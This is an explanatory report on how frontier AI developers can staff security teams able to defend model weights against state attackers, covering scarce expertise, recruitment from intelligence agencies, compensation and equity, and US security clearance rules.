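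Slow hiring of senior staff matters more to a developer than the workforce gap does. Anthropic requires at least eight years' experience for some security posts. That falls within SANS's mid-level band, where a third of respondents need at least six months to fill a post, and the people who lead Anthropic's defences may need to come from the bands above. The SL5 Task Force allows six months for the switch to SL5. At the speed most organisations report, a developer that began recruiting senior staff only after deciding to adopt SL5 would still have empty posts when those six months ended. More money might shorten the search, but probably by less if several developers are bidding for the same people.

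These surveys sort people by role, skill and years of experience, and none of those categories captures whom someone has defended against.

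## Why few people have defended a company against a state

Most defenders never knowingly face a state attacker, so they have no chance to learn how to stop one. Suppose the leading cyber powers together launched 500 operations a year against targets chosen at random from 50,000 large firms. Each firm would be attacked once a century on average, and an engineer who worked at one for thirty years would have about a one-in-four chance of seeing an attack. In reality, states repeatedly target the few companies that have what they want, so those companies, and the agencies and specialist firms that help them, employ most of the people who know how such attacks unfold.

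### What a state intrusion teaches

A criminal who wants a ransom eventually has to announce himself, but a spy tries to stay unnoticed for months or years. He often uses real employees' passwords, so defenders have to recognise him by small oddities. Removing him is also difficult, because disconnecting the first infected machine warns him while he may still control ten others. The team may therefore watch him for weeks, work out everything he can reach, and then shut him out everywhere at once, though he steals more if it waits too long. People mostly learn when to act by working under someone who has made that decision before.

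Cases involving state attackers are long, so even someone at a heavily targeted company may have handled only a few in a decade. Secrecy also keeps others from learning from them. Soon after Google disclosed a major break-in in 2010, the security company Sophos wrote in *Operation Aurora* that spies operating from China had been stealing company and state secrets for at least five years with little public acknowledgement. Much government work is classified, so a former analyst may be unable to tell an interviewer what he did, let alone teach it.

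Knowledge of how to defend a company against a state spreads largely between people who trust each other. In its job posting for a *Principal Threat Intelligence Lead*, Anthropic looks for someone who hears when hackers break into other companies and who gets the technical traces of the attack from the victims. Such relationships take years to build, and a newcomer can't get them from a course.

### Where people get the experience

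Several kinds of employer produce defenders with this background, though each leaves gaps:

- Signals-intelligence agencies, such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), intercept communications and break into foreign networks. Their staff know how a state plans an operation, but may never have had to protect a company whose researchers can argue with a security rule or resign over it.
- Counter-intelligence services, including the FBI's, investigate spies and the people they recruit. This is good preparation for insider-threat work and much less so for securing a computing cluster.
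- A few large technology firms defend themselves against states continuously. Google and Microsoft had invested in counter-espionage for years by the time of Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios that some smaller companies he had advised hadn't thought about it at all.
- Incident-response companies, such as Mandiant, send staff from one victim to the next. These people see many intrusions, but usually leave once the intruder is gone and don't have to live with the defences they recommend.
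- Defence contractors hold military secrets, so spies have targeted them for a long time. A senior member of Lockheed Martin's incident-response team wrote SANS's *The Rights and Wrongs of the Google Hack*, which criticised Google for taking a risk in its response that he considered unnecessary.

### How Google built a team after Operation Aurora

A company can gain experience defending against a state by suffering a break-in, as Google did in Operation Aurora. Before the attack, Google already had security engineers who checked systems before launch and analysts who watched the network day and night, according to the podcast Darknet Diaries.

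Another podcast, Malicious Life, dates the start of the attackers' preparations to April 2009, when a foreign group began writing code to exploit a flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. A researcher reported the same flaw to Microsoft about four months later, but Microsoft planned to fix it only in a browser update that was still half a year away. Then a Google employee clicked on a malicious link in a chat program, which let the attackers in.

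Google detected the attackers in mid-December, some eight months after their preparations began, and by then they had stolen intellectual property. In *A new approach to China* (12 January 2010), Google wrote that they had also targeted at least twenty other large firms, in industries including finance and chemicals. It had already changed its infrastructure in response, and it was notifying the other firms and working with the US authorities. Google said it was unusual to share so much about an attack, which supports the point that companies usually keep attacks secret.

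Google then hired people who knew this kind of attacker. A press report quoted by the hardware news site DV Hardware describes the company recruiting experts from the NSA and Silicon Valley, building a group to analyse threats, and designing a new security infrastructure. This second-hand quotation is thin evidence of how Google recruited, but its outline fits the company's own account. Google (2022) treats Aurora as a turning point and presents the Threat Analysis Group, the detection and response team and the red team as central to its defence. Google also created Project Zero, its team of zero-day hunters, though not until 2014.

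Besides its recruits from the NSA, Google already had many engineers who could rebuild its systems around what the recruits knew. A developer that hired only former intelligence staff would gain their knowledge but lack the engineers to act on it.

Copying Google is also difficult because Google learned from a successful theft. It lost intellectual property in Operation Aurora, but it kept its business and had years to improve its security. An AI developer can't recall stolen model weights, so it needs experienced people before a similar attack, when executives may still doubt that the threat justifies the expense.

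### The careers of the security chiefs

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's first chief information security officer (the executive in charge of security), joined in April 2023 after more than a decade at Google, according to a biography published by the data company Databricks for its 2026 conference. He had most recently led security for the infrastructure behind the Chrome browser, where he worked on defence against advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers, usually backed by a state, who stay in a network for a long time). Clinton must have joined Google by early 2013, so he may have learned much of this in the organisation that Google built after Aurora.

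Anthropic later hired Vitaly Gudanets from Netflix as its security chief and kept Clinton as his deputy, The Stack reported. Gudanets had worked at Google before Netflix. A streaming company is a less obvious target for spies than a browser used by billions of people, so Anthropic may have wanted Gudanets mainly for his experience running a large security department. With Clinton as deputy, the chief didn't need to have every qualification himself.

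Dane Stuckey became OpenAI's security chief in October 2024. Ten months later the company hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as global head of corporate security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation that also found that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles. Google DeepMind can presumably draw on the existing teams of its parent company, Google.

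The people who have defended companies against states run security teams or work in them. The best-known former intelligence officials at the developers hold board or advisory roles instead. Paul Nakasone, who once ran the NSA, sits on OpenAI's board and its safety and security committee. David Cohen, twice a deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director, belong to the national security advisory council that Anthropic set up in August 2025.

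Press coverage often mixes up the two groups. Dagens PS's *AI-jättarna slåss om oväntad kompetens*, for example, lists a former deputy CIA director and a former NSA director among people who have found jobs at AI companies. Board members and advisers can explain to executives what a state can do, and their contacts may help with recruitment. But they don't investigate alerts or design networks, so they wouldn't count towards the ten experienced members that RAND wants on a security team at SL4.

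### Recruiting former intelligence officers

In November 2026, Reuters reported that AI companies were recruiting former intelligence officers to protect them from espionage. The report, published in The Straits Times as *Help wanted*, quotes the workforce-data company Revelio Labs calling counter-intelligence hiring a new phenomenon at frontier AI firms. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia had started explicitly advertising these jobs only in the previous couple of years, mostly at salaries between $200,000 and $500,000.

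Revelio's counts of counter-intelligence hires are small but rising quickly. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reported that Anthropic hired nine people for this work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 by mid-November. OpenAI went from nine in 2025 to 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. If these are all real hires, the three companies hired 71 people in less than eleven months, so at least some candidates must have been available.

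The category is vague, however, and may include insider-risk analysts who have never dealt with a foreign intelligence service. Other coverage leaves it unclear whether Revelio counted hires or job advertisements. If it counted advertisements, the figure of 33 would not show whether Anthropic hired anyone.

Christopher Falkenberg, a former US Secret Service agent who runs a security consultancy, told Reuters that demand exceeds the supply of people with relevant experience. A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), turned this into a claim that OpenAI and Anthropic still can't find people. But Falkenberg also said that AI firms had "snapped up a lot of security talent", which suggests that the developers may be managing to hire scarce people while other employers struggle to. He also has a commercial interest in describing this expertise as scarce, since his company sells it.

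AI developers compete with other companies for these people. The Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips, hired a former deputy director of Dutch military intelligence in 2024. It asks applicants for an intelligence officer's post in Taiwan to have at least ten years of counter-intelligence experience.

Job cuts at US government agencies could enlarge the supply of experienced defenders. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, wrote that better pay was already drawing technical people out of government. It also thought the government was unlikely to permanently hire the AI security specialists it lacks, because of the drive to shrink the federal workforce. LawAI counts people who evaluate models or study misbehaving AI systems among these specialists, along with those who fight hackers, so its findings apply only partly to experienced defenders.

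It is uncertain how many such defenders left government in the cuts of 2025 and 2026. Total job losses are a poor guide because they also include lawyers, trainers and first-year staff, and the NSA keeps the size of its workforce secret. A large wave of departures would give developers more people to hire now but could leave fewer later, because people who leave an agency can no longer train new defenders there.

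### Which jobs ask for state experience

Developers' job listings suggest that most senior posts don't require experience of state attackers, so developers can fill those posts from outside this small group. The listing for Anthropic's *Security Engineer*, a threat-intelligence post, mentions state attackers, while the one for OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* lists ordinary skills in detection and cloud systems. OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* and *Senior Global Security Investigator* fall between these two.

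| Post | Minimum experience | Knowledge of attackers | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, principal threat-intelligence lead | 15 years | Expert, with close ties to teams that states target | Can analyse malware and network traffic personally |
| Anthropic, threat-intelligence engineer | 5 years | Deep knowledge of particular state or advanced criminal groups | Production-quality Python or similar |
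| OpenAI, technical threat investigator | No number given | Has investigated sophisticated attackers | Strong scripting and tool building |
| OpenAI, senior global security investigator | 8 years | Counter-intelligence is one of several accepted backgrounds | Technical background |
| OpenAI, insider-threat engineer | 5 years | Current attack methods, with no mention of states | Operating systems, Kubernetes (which manages programs across many servers), cloud and scripting |

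Even a candidate for Anthropic's threat-intelligence engineer role could qualify with knowledge of advanced criminals alone, and the company's insider-risk investigators don't need counter-intelligence experience. On this evidence, experience of defending against states is essential for at most a minority of posts. But an employer may have stopped asking for that experience because it couldn't find people who had it, so a missing requirement doesn't prove that the experience is unnecessary.

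OpenAI's experience requirements for investigators, by contrast, seem to have risen. Huxiu reports that the company asked for three years in early 2024. A January 2025 version of OpenAI's *Insider Risk Investigator* listing required five, and the senior post of 2026 requires eight, so the company now needs people who were already investigating cases by about 2018. The change doesn't show that OpenAI found three years too little, because these aren't quite the same job and a growing team needs leaders.

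Some tasks require a background that is rare outside government. Dagens PS reported that Anthropic was looking for an engineer to find listening devices and unauthorised radio transmitters in its data centres, and to stop information leaking through electromagnetic signals from electronic equipment. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* reported that when the company announced its office sweeps in spring 2025, it also said it would look for expertise in incident response and advanced persistent threats. An engineer can move a company's secrets onto well-designed hardware without any experience of spies, but someone has to tell him which attacks the design must withstand.

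The hardest posts to fill combine this experience with other skills. Anthropic wants the threat-intelligence engineer to know particular attackers, build software, and bring an existing network of contacts. It also wants the lead to have recruited and developed a strong team and briefed executives or senior officials. Each requirement is reasonable, but together they exclude most people who have worked against states.

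Suppose 1,000 people outside government have helped lead a defence against a state attacker. If 40 per cent of them can write production-quality software, 400 remain. If 30 per cent of those have built a team, 120 remain, and if a quarter of those have current contacts at other targeted companies, 30 remain. If one in five of those would change jobs in a given year, frontier AI developers would be competing for six people. An employer that required only experience defending against a state would have 200 candidates, one in five of the original 1,000.

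These percentages are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the skills are unrelated. People who have built teams probably have more contacts than average, which would raise the true number, but many of them stopped writing code years ago, which would lower it. The mix of skills still probably matters more than the size of the pool, since five AI developers hiring ten experienced people each would need only 50 of the 1,000.

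A developer can avoid part of the problem by splitting the job between a former intelligence analyst and a strong engineer. Anthropic instead wants its threat-intelligence engineer to do both parts, without having to "hand requirements to someone else to get tooling built". That is understandable on a small team, because two people cost more than one and can misunderstand each other. But listings often describe an ideal candidate, and Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification.

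### How long the pool takes to double

Experienced defenders become more numerous only when new people gain the experience faster than others leave the field. Let *P* be the number of experienced people outside government, *q* the fraction who retire or change profession each year, and *n* the number who join the pool each year, either through work at companies or by leaving an agency. Next year's pool is then

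*P* × (1 − *q*) + *n*.

Suppose the pool has 1,000 people, 5 per cent leave each year and 150 join. In the first year it grows by 100. Growth then slows because more people leave as the pool gets larger. The pool takes between 13 and 14 years to reach 2,000. The table shows the effect of changing one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumption | Years until the pool reaches 2,000 |
|---|---|
| As above | 13.5 |
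| Employers start training twice as many people today, and training takes six years | 8 |
| Only 3 per cent leave each year | 9.5 |
| Government cuts add 200 people at once | 11.5 |
| Government cuts add 200 people at once, but only 120 join each year afterwards | 21 |

None of these figures is a measurement, but they are useful for comparison. Keeping experienced people in the field helps almost as much as doubling the number of people in training, and it works immediately. Government cuts enlarge the pool in the short run, but if they also lead agencies to train fewer people, the pool is smaller after about six years than it would have been without the cuts.

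One developer can expand its security team much faster than the pool of experienced defenders grows if it hires from Google, an incident-response company or another developer, but its rivals can't all do the same at once. The SL5 Task Force's target is 2028 or 2029, but people who start six years of training in 2026 won't finish before 2032. Until then, developers that want more of these defenders will have to hire them from the agencies and companies that already employ them.

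## Pay at AI developers, technology companies, finance and government

To hire an experienced security specialist from a government agency or another company, an AI developer has to offer more than that person would give up by leaving. Salary is only part of this, because senior engineers in the technology industry receive much of their pay in company shares. The value of those shares depends on when the engineers receive them, whether they can sell them and what happens to the price.

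### What an offer is worth

Total compensation is salary, bonus and the yearly value of company shares. A company usually promises shares in one large grant and hands them over gradually, often over four years, a process called vesting. An employee who leaves keeps the shares that have vested and loses the rest. Grants can consist of restricted stock units, which are promises of whole shares, or options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed exercise price. Options are worth something only if the share price rises above the exercise price.

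The yearly value of an offer is roughly

*S* + *B* + (1 − *d*) × *G* / *v*,

where *S* is salary, *B* is the expected bonus, *G* is the value of the share grant on the day of the offer, *v* is the number of years over which it vests, and *d* is a discount for shares that the employee can't sell freely.

The discount *d* is close to zero for shares in a listed company that he can sell as soon as they vest. It is higher for shares in a private company, because he can't pay a mortgage with them and the company may fail before he can sell. The value of *d* also depends on the person. A young engineer with savings might apply a discount of 20 per cent, a parent with large debts might treat the shares as worthless, and someone convinced that the price will soar could use a negative discount.

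New options are harder to value because their exercise price normally equals the current share price. They would yield no profit if cashed in immediately, so the candidate has to guess how far the share price will rise.

### Salaries in the developers' listings

Anthropic and OpenAI publish salary ranges in their job listings, but not the size of their share grants. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) pays $405,000 to $485,000 and requires at least eight years' experience. The work may include designing systems that protect model weights. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* also covers access to weights. Its salary range starts at $266,000, but the listing sets no minimum experience, so the post may span several levels of seniority. The table also includes Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Detection & Response* (2026), its *Staff+ Application Security Engineer*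 (2025), which was still open in August 2026, and three more OpenAI posts.

| Post | Annual salary, without shares |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, software security (staff level) | $405,000–$485,000 |
| Anthropic, application security (staff level) | $320,000–$485,000 |
| Anthropic, detection and response | $300,000–$405,000 |
| OpenAI, offensive security for agent products | $277,600–$490,000 |
| OpenAI, infrastructure security | $266,000–$445,000 |
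| OpenAI, insider threats (highest-paid cities, November 2025) | $325,000–$405,000 |
| OpenAI, detection and response | $293,000–$385,000 |

Reuters reported that most counter-intelligence posts pay $200,000 to $500,000. In the same report, published in The Straits Times, Kathy Lavinder, who runs a specialist recruitment firm, said that top corporate security chiefs can earn $1 million to $4 million a year, depending on stock awards. This is one recruiter's estimate for companies in general, and recruiters benefit when employers expect to pay a lot.

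The US government can't match these salaries. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most white-collar federal staff, has a ceiling of just under $200,000 in 2026, though some cyber posts are on special systems that can pay more. For someone at the General Schedule ceiling, the lowest salary in Anthropic's three listings would be a rise of about 50 per cent before any shares. Government does offer a pension, job security and work that would be illegal outside government. But an agency that loses someone to a developer usually can't make a counter-offer.

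### Three offers to the same engineer

A senior security engineer with private-sector experience can earn more outside government. Large technology companies such as Google, Meta, Apple and Microsoft typically pay a salary, a bonus and shares that staff can sell as soon as they vest. Trading firms pay mainly in cash, much of it as a bonus that depends on the year's profits. Banks tend to pay less than trading firms and often hold back part of large bonuses for several years.

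The table compares three employers and shows the AI developer before and after it goes public. Only the developer's salary comes from a job listing, as the midpoint of Anthropic's range for software security. The other amounts are assumptions chosen to illustrate the formula, not typical pay at any company.

| Offer | Salary | Bonus | Shares per year | Discount | Yearly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
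| AI developer, unlisted | $445,000 | none | $600,000 | 40% | $805,000 |
| AI developer, listed | $445,000 | none | $600,000 | 0% | $1,045,000 |
| Large technology company | $300,000 | $60,000 | $350,000 | 0% | $710,000 |
| Trading firm | $300,000 | $450,000 | none | – | $750,000 |

The unlisted developer's advantage depends on the candidate's attitude to risk. At a discount of about 49 per cent, its offer is worth the same as the trading firm's, and at 56 per cent it is worth the same as the technology company's. Candidates with different attitudes to risk could therefore reasonably choose different offers.

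The assumed $600,000 a year in shares may be low. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* gives figures from Anthropic's prospectus that imply a total cost of about $26.6 billion for restricted stock units outstanding in June 2026. That is about $5 million for each of the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September, or $1.25 million a year, since most of the units vest over four years. But executives and star researchers may raise the average a lot, so the example uses less than half of it for a security engineer.

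An AI developer as successful as Anthropic can afford such offers. A Barron's article republished by Mint reported that Anthropic's revenue per employee was $6.6 million over 12 months, up from $1.4 million the year before. At $1,045,000 each, the 100 security staff that RAND suggests as a minimum for SL4 would cost about $105 million a year. Anthropic took in more than that a day on average in the third quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It still made an operating loss that quarter because it spends so much on computing, but security salaries are too small a part of its costs to explain many empty posts.

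### Researchers and security staff

Published salaries don't show that Anthropic pays researchers more than security staff. One Anthropic listing, for machine-learning research in cybersecurity, offers a base salary of $300,000 to $405,000. The detection and response post has the same range, and the staff-level software security post starts at $405,000. But one research post is a small sample, and the posts may differ in seniority.

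Any large gap between the pay of researchers and security engineers is probably in their shares. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million to join its AI effort. Altman had an interest in making a rival look desperate, and at most a few people received such offers, but nobody has reported anything similar for a security engineer. A researcher who finds a better training method can improve every later model, and if his employer won't pay him for it, he can often raise money for his own company. A security engineer's best work prevents a theft, and the value of that is hard to prove.

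This gap need not stop a developer from hiring security staff, since most security staff couldn't take a researcher's job. But the research post lists professional experience in security engineering and in detection and response as an advantage, so a developer's research teams may compete with its security department for the few who could. A security manager who hires an engineer who also understands machine learning may later lose that engineer to a research team.

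### From speculative shares to a public listing

Early recruits had little reason to expect to become rich. Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that Anthropic had grown from 85 to 300 people in a year, probably 2023, while OpenAI had reached 770. Anthropic's revenue for 2023 was $41 million. Options granted through 2023 and still outstanding at the end of that year had an average exercise price of 52 cents, according to *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report carried by VCCircle. A security engineer who left Google for Anthropic then would have given up shares he could sell for options that might never be worth anything.

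By late May 2026, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a stock-market listing. In November, it priced its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at about $1.1 trillion based on outstanding shares, or $1.5 trillion including shares promised to staff and others. Trading began on 19 November. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Anthropic (2026) announced the next day that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold.

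The listing should make Anthropic's offers more attractive to cautious candidates, because the value of its shares no longer depends on a sale that may never happen. Staff at Google and Meta already had this advantage. OpenAI was still unlisted, and The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) names it as the industry's next major listing. At the 40 per cent discount in the example, an unlisted developer would have to offer $1 million a year in shares to match $600,000 from a listed one. OpenAI has let staff sell some of their shares in organised sales, so the discount is probably smaller for many candidates.

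A candidate who hoped to get rich may find Anthropic less attractive after the listing. Options granted in 2024 had an average exercise price of $1.30, and the share price had risen 64-fold by the listing. Another 64-fold rise would value Anthropic at about $96 trillion, not far below world economic output of $118 trillion in 2025. A senior engineer who joins in 2027 can expect good pay, but probably less than an assistant hired in 2024 may have gained. Anthropic advertised one administrative job in May 2024 at $140,000 to $190,000 and said equity would be a major part of the compensation.

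Marcelo Ballve, head of research at the private-markets firm Sacra, told Reuters that after the listing Anthropic will probably offer new hires shares only if they are top talent. Senior security staff would presumably qualify, but an ordinary analyst who handles security alerts might not.

### What holds people where they are

Shares also make people harder to hire away. Suppose a large technology company granted an engineer $1.4 million in shares over four years, and the share price doubled in the first two. The remaining half of his grant would then be worth $1.4 million and vest at $700,000 a year. With the salary and bonus from the earlier example, he would earn $1,060,000 a year by staying, slightly more than the listed AI developer's offer. To hire him, the developer may have to replace the shares he would lose, on top of its normal grant.

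The same mechanism makes it harder for AI developers to hire from each other. For example, an Anthropic engineer who received 100,000 options at $1.30 in November 2024, vesting evenly over four years, would have held options worth $8.17 million at the listing price of $83 a share. Half would not yet have vested. Leaving then would have meant losing about $4.1 million, so a rival would have needed to add roughly $2 million a year to its usual offer for the next two years.

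Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion at the end of September 2026, of which about $46 billion had not vested, giving them a reason to stay. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million*, put total staff wealth at $232 billion at the listing price, or about $44 million per employee. That average is a poor guide to what a typical employee would lose by leaving, because it includes shares already earned and is inflated by the largest holdings. Hill.com, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimates that about 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million. Sacra estimates that roughly the same number of current and former employees hold at least $1 million in vested shares. Both estimates rely on models, and Reuters couldn't verify either.

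Many counter-intelligence staff would probably lose much less by leaving. If Revelio's figures do count hires, 33 of the 56 people Anthropic has hired for this work since 2024 joined in 2026. A grant priced at the May valuation had gained less than 60 per cent by the listing. The people a rival would most like to hire may therefore be cheaper to poach than an average research assistant.

Limits on selling shares give employees less reason to stay than vesting does. Anthropic let non-founder employees sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first trading day and will allow up to another 35 per cent after it reports its 2026 results. After that, most must schedule sales in advance, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling. These rules delay sales but don't require anyone to stay at the company.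 The sale restrictions in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* also cover former employees, so resigning doesn't by itself mean losing vested shares.

The listing may weaken one reason for staying. At many private companies, employees who leave must soon pay to exercise their options, and may owe tax on shares they can't sell. Once the shares trade publicly, employees can sell some to cover these costs.

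Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* appeared on the day of the listing, too early for an answer. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reported that Andrew Benson, Hill.com's chief executive, said Anthropic had seen very little attrition because staff understood what they would give up. His comment describes the years before the listing, when leaving meant missing it. A better test of whether staff will leave will come in 2027, once they can sell almost half their holdings.

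Developers don't publish how many security candidates turn them down, or why. Judging by the salaries and shares, Anthropic and OpenAI probably lose few candidates over pay alone when hiring from government or from companies whose shares have stagnated. They may still lose people over pay at technology companies whose shares have risen steeply, and at trading firms, where some prefer cash. Anthropic did hire its security chief from Netflix, though, which pays well.

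Some candidates care more about location than about another $100,000. Many people with intelligence experience live near Washington, while the developers' main offices are in San Francisco. Anthropic lists Washington as a possible location for its detection and response post, and its application-security post is open to remote staff who travel. But Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) requires on-site work. OpenAI allows remote work in the United States for several security posts, but pay depends on location. The November 2025 copy of its insider-threat listing gives a maximum salary of $405,000 in San Francisco, New York and Seattle, and $324,000 in the lowest-paid areas.

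Stronger protection will make this harder. Engineers can review code from home, but they have to be on site to inspect a chip or repair an isolated network. As a developer moves towards SL5, it will have to persuade more of its senior staff to live near its secure sites.

Anthropic also doesn't want candidates to care too much about money. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, reported that the company asks them what they would do if its stock fell to zero. This may screen out people who would leave for a slightly better offer, which is sensible when hiring people to guard valuable secrets. It also means that raising pay adds fewer suitable candidates than applicants.

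### Why higher pay adds few defenders at first

A pay rise helps a developer less when more of its rivals do the same. Suppose there are 1,000 experienced defenders outside government, and five developers employ 40 of them each. If one developer raises its offers by 20 per cent, it might quickly hire 20 people, many of them from its four rivals. If all five raise their offers by the same amount, none becomes more attractive than the others, and they can gain only from the 800 people who work elsewhere. If 5 per cent of those people move, each developer gains eight, and the companies they left have 40 posts to fill and weaker defences.

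Higher pay can quickly increase the total number of defenders only by drawing people out of agencies, persuading older staff to postpone retirement or bringing back people who left for other work. New defenders take years to train, so a student who starts in 2026 has to guess what the job will pay in the 2030s. If too many students respond to high salaries, they may all finish training at about the same time and push pay down, a pattern economists call a cobweb cycle.

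Very high pay can also shrink the pool of defenders, because people who have made enough money may stop working. In the earlier model, the pool took 13.5 years to double if 5 per cent of its members left each year, and almost 29 years if 7 per cent left. Windfalls at AI developers alone probably wouldn't have such a large effect. If developers employed a fifth of the pool, the share of their experienced staff who quit the profession each year would have to triple, from 5 to 15 per cent, to raise the overall rate to 7 per cent.

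Even a rich developer has a reason not to keep raising its offers. A new recruit who earns more than his colleagues may prompt them to ask for the same. If *L* people already work at the old pay and the developer raises everyone to the new rate, the cost of one more hire is

*w* + *L* × Δ*w*,

where *w* is the new hire's pay and Δ*w* is the rise for each existing employee. Suppose a developer has 20 senior security staff on $1 million each, and the next candidate wants $1.2 million. Hiring him would then cost $5.2 million a year: his own $1.2 million plus $4 million in rises for the others. A one-off signing bonus would cost much less, as long as his new colleagues didn't hear about it.

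## Security clearances and nationality rules

A developer can pay a former intelligence officer several times their old salary, but it can't restore their access to government secrets. In the United States, that access depends on two government decisions. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information, usually up to the Secret or Top Secret level. A facility clearance makes a company eligible to do classified work. A person with a security clearance can't use it at a company that lacks a facility clearance.

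Most defensive work at a developer requires neither a security clearance nor a particular nationality, because model weights are private property, not classified information. Clearances matter when a developer wants classified warnings about its attackers, sells to military and intelligence customers, or adopts the strictest measures for protecting algorithmic insights, which include employing cleared staff.

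### How a company gets a facility clearance

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, handles most facility clearances. A company needs DCSA's approval before it can provide the US government with goods or services that involve classified information, according to the agency's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI*.

Federal regulations bar a company from applying for its own facility clearance, Jones points out in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, so someone else has to sponsor it. According to Cooley GO, the law firm Cooley's website for start-ups, the sponsor is either the government customer or a contractor that already has a clearance. The company also has to need access to classified information, normally because it has won a contract that involves such information, or in some cases because it is pursuing one. DCSA then checks that the need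 is genuine. A developer with only commercial customers may therefore be unable to get a clearance, even if a foreign government wants its weights.

The company's key managers need personal clearances too, according to a DCSA briefing in AUECO's *How to become a cleared facility* (2022), a presentation for universities. These managers normally include the most senior executive, the security officer and the person responsible for countering insider threats. All three must be US citizens.

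DCSA also reviews the company for foreign ownership, control or influence, which means a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified contracts. According to DCSA's *Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence*, this power counts even if nobody has used it, and the company can't get a clearance until it has resolved the problem. A board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified matters may be enough for a small stake, but if the stake is a controlling one, the company may have to put the investor's votes in the hands of cleared US citizens.

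AI developers have raised money from many countries, so this review could take some time. For example, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company Humain invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought it in February 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. A minority stake without a board seat gives an investor little control, so it need not prevent a clearance, but the company has to disclose it if it is large enough. The Pentagon has also proposed a rule that would extend foreign-ownership requirements to more of its suppliers, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

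DCSA doesn't publish a processing time for facility clearances. It handles about 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and was returning 67 per cent of them as incomplete in December 2025, according to Jones, who writes for a job board for cleared workers. Companies probably need fewer than three attempts on average. Three would be the average if every attempt had the same one-in-three chance of acceptance, but companies can correct their mistakes.

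### How a person gets a clearance

A cleared company can nominate employees whose work requires access to classified information. Candidates fill in a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers against records and, for Top Secret, interview the candidates and people who know them. Officials assess the results under 13 guidelines, which include foreign influence, finances and personal conduct. They consider whether a brother in Beijing or a large debt, for example, would give someone a way to put pressure on the candidate, but neither is automatically disqualifying. Automated checks continue for as long as the person holds the clearance.

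Only US citizens can hold an ordinary clearance, but they need not have been born in the country. A non-citizen with rare skills can occasionally get a limited authorisation, up to the Secret level.

In the quarter to September 2025, a Secret case took 109 days from start to finish, against a target of 40, and a Top Secret case took 220 days, against a target of 75. These figures come from *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, on the same job board's blog, and are more than a year old. If the delays have continued, a developer that applied for Top Secret clearances the day it decided to switch to SL5 would still be waiting when the SL5 Task Force's six months ended. A company can submit a candidate before they join, but the candidate must start work within 45 days of the clearance decision.

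People who leave cleared work lose their access but still have to keep the secrets they learned. Under the traditional rule, they can return to a cleared post within about two years without a full new investigation. An NSA analyst who left in January 2027 to join a developer without a facility clearance would have until about January 2029 to return on those terms.

Defence contractors often pay more for people with a current clearance, because hiring them saves months of waiting. An analyst who moves to an AI developer would lose that advantage if he stayed away from cleared work too long. A developer with classified contracts can avoid this problem for staff who work on them, but not for everyone, because contractors aren't allowed to keep a reserve of cleared employees in case they become useful later.

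### What a clearance gives a defender

A clearance makes its holder eligible to receive classified warnings, but an agency must also decide that they need to know. These warnings can be much more specific than public advice. For example, an agency that intercepts a foreign intelligence service's messages may learn which developer the service is targeting or which supplier it plans to go through.

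A classified warning is hard to act on when the engineers who must respond to it lack clearances. Suppose an agency tells a developer's cleared head of security that spies have tampered with one manufacturer's network switches. The head of security can order engineers to replace the switches, but can't tell uncleared engineers why or record the reason in the company's ordinary software. The engineers may give the job a low priority, or miss an older switch that was left off the list. If the agency writes an unclassified version, the whole team can use it, though it will probably contain less detail.

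One cleared executive is therefore enough to receive a warning, but a developer probably needs several cleared people to use it well, including at least a network engineer, an investigator and someone who can take over at night.

Clearance investigators look for dishonesty, divided loyalties and vulnerability to pressure. They don't assess skill at security, so a lawyer can pass as easily as an incident responder. They can also miss spies. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both held clearances while they spied for Moscow.

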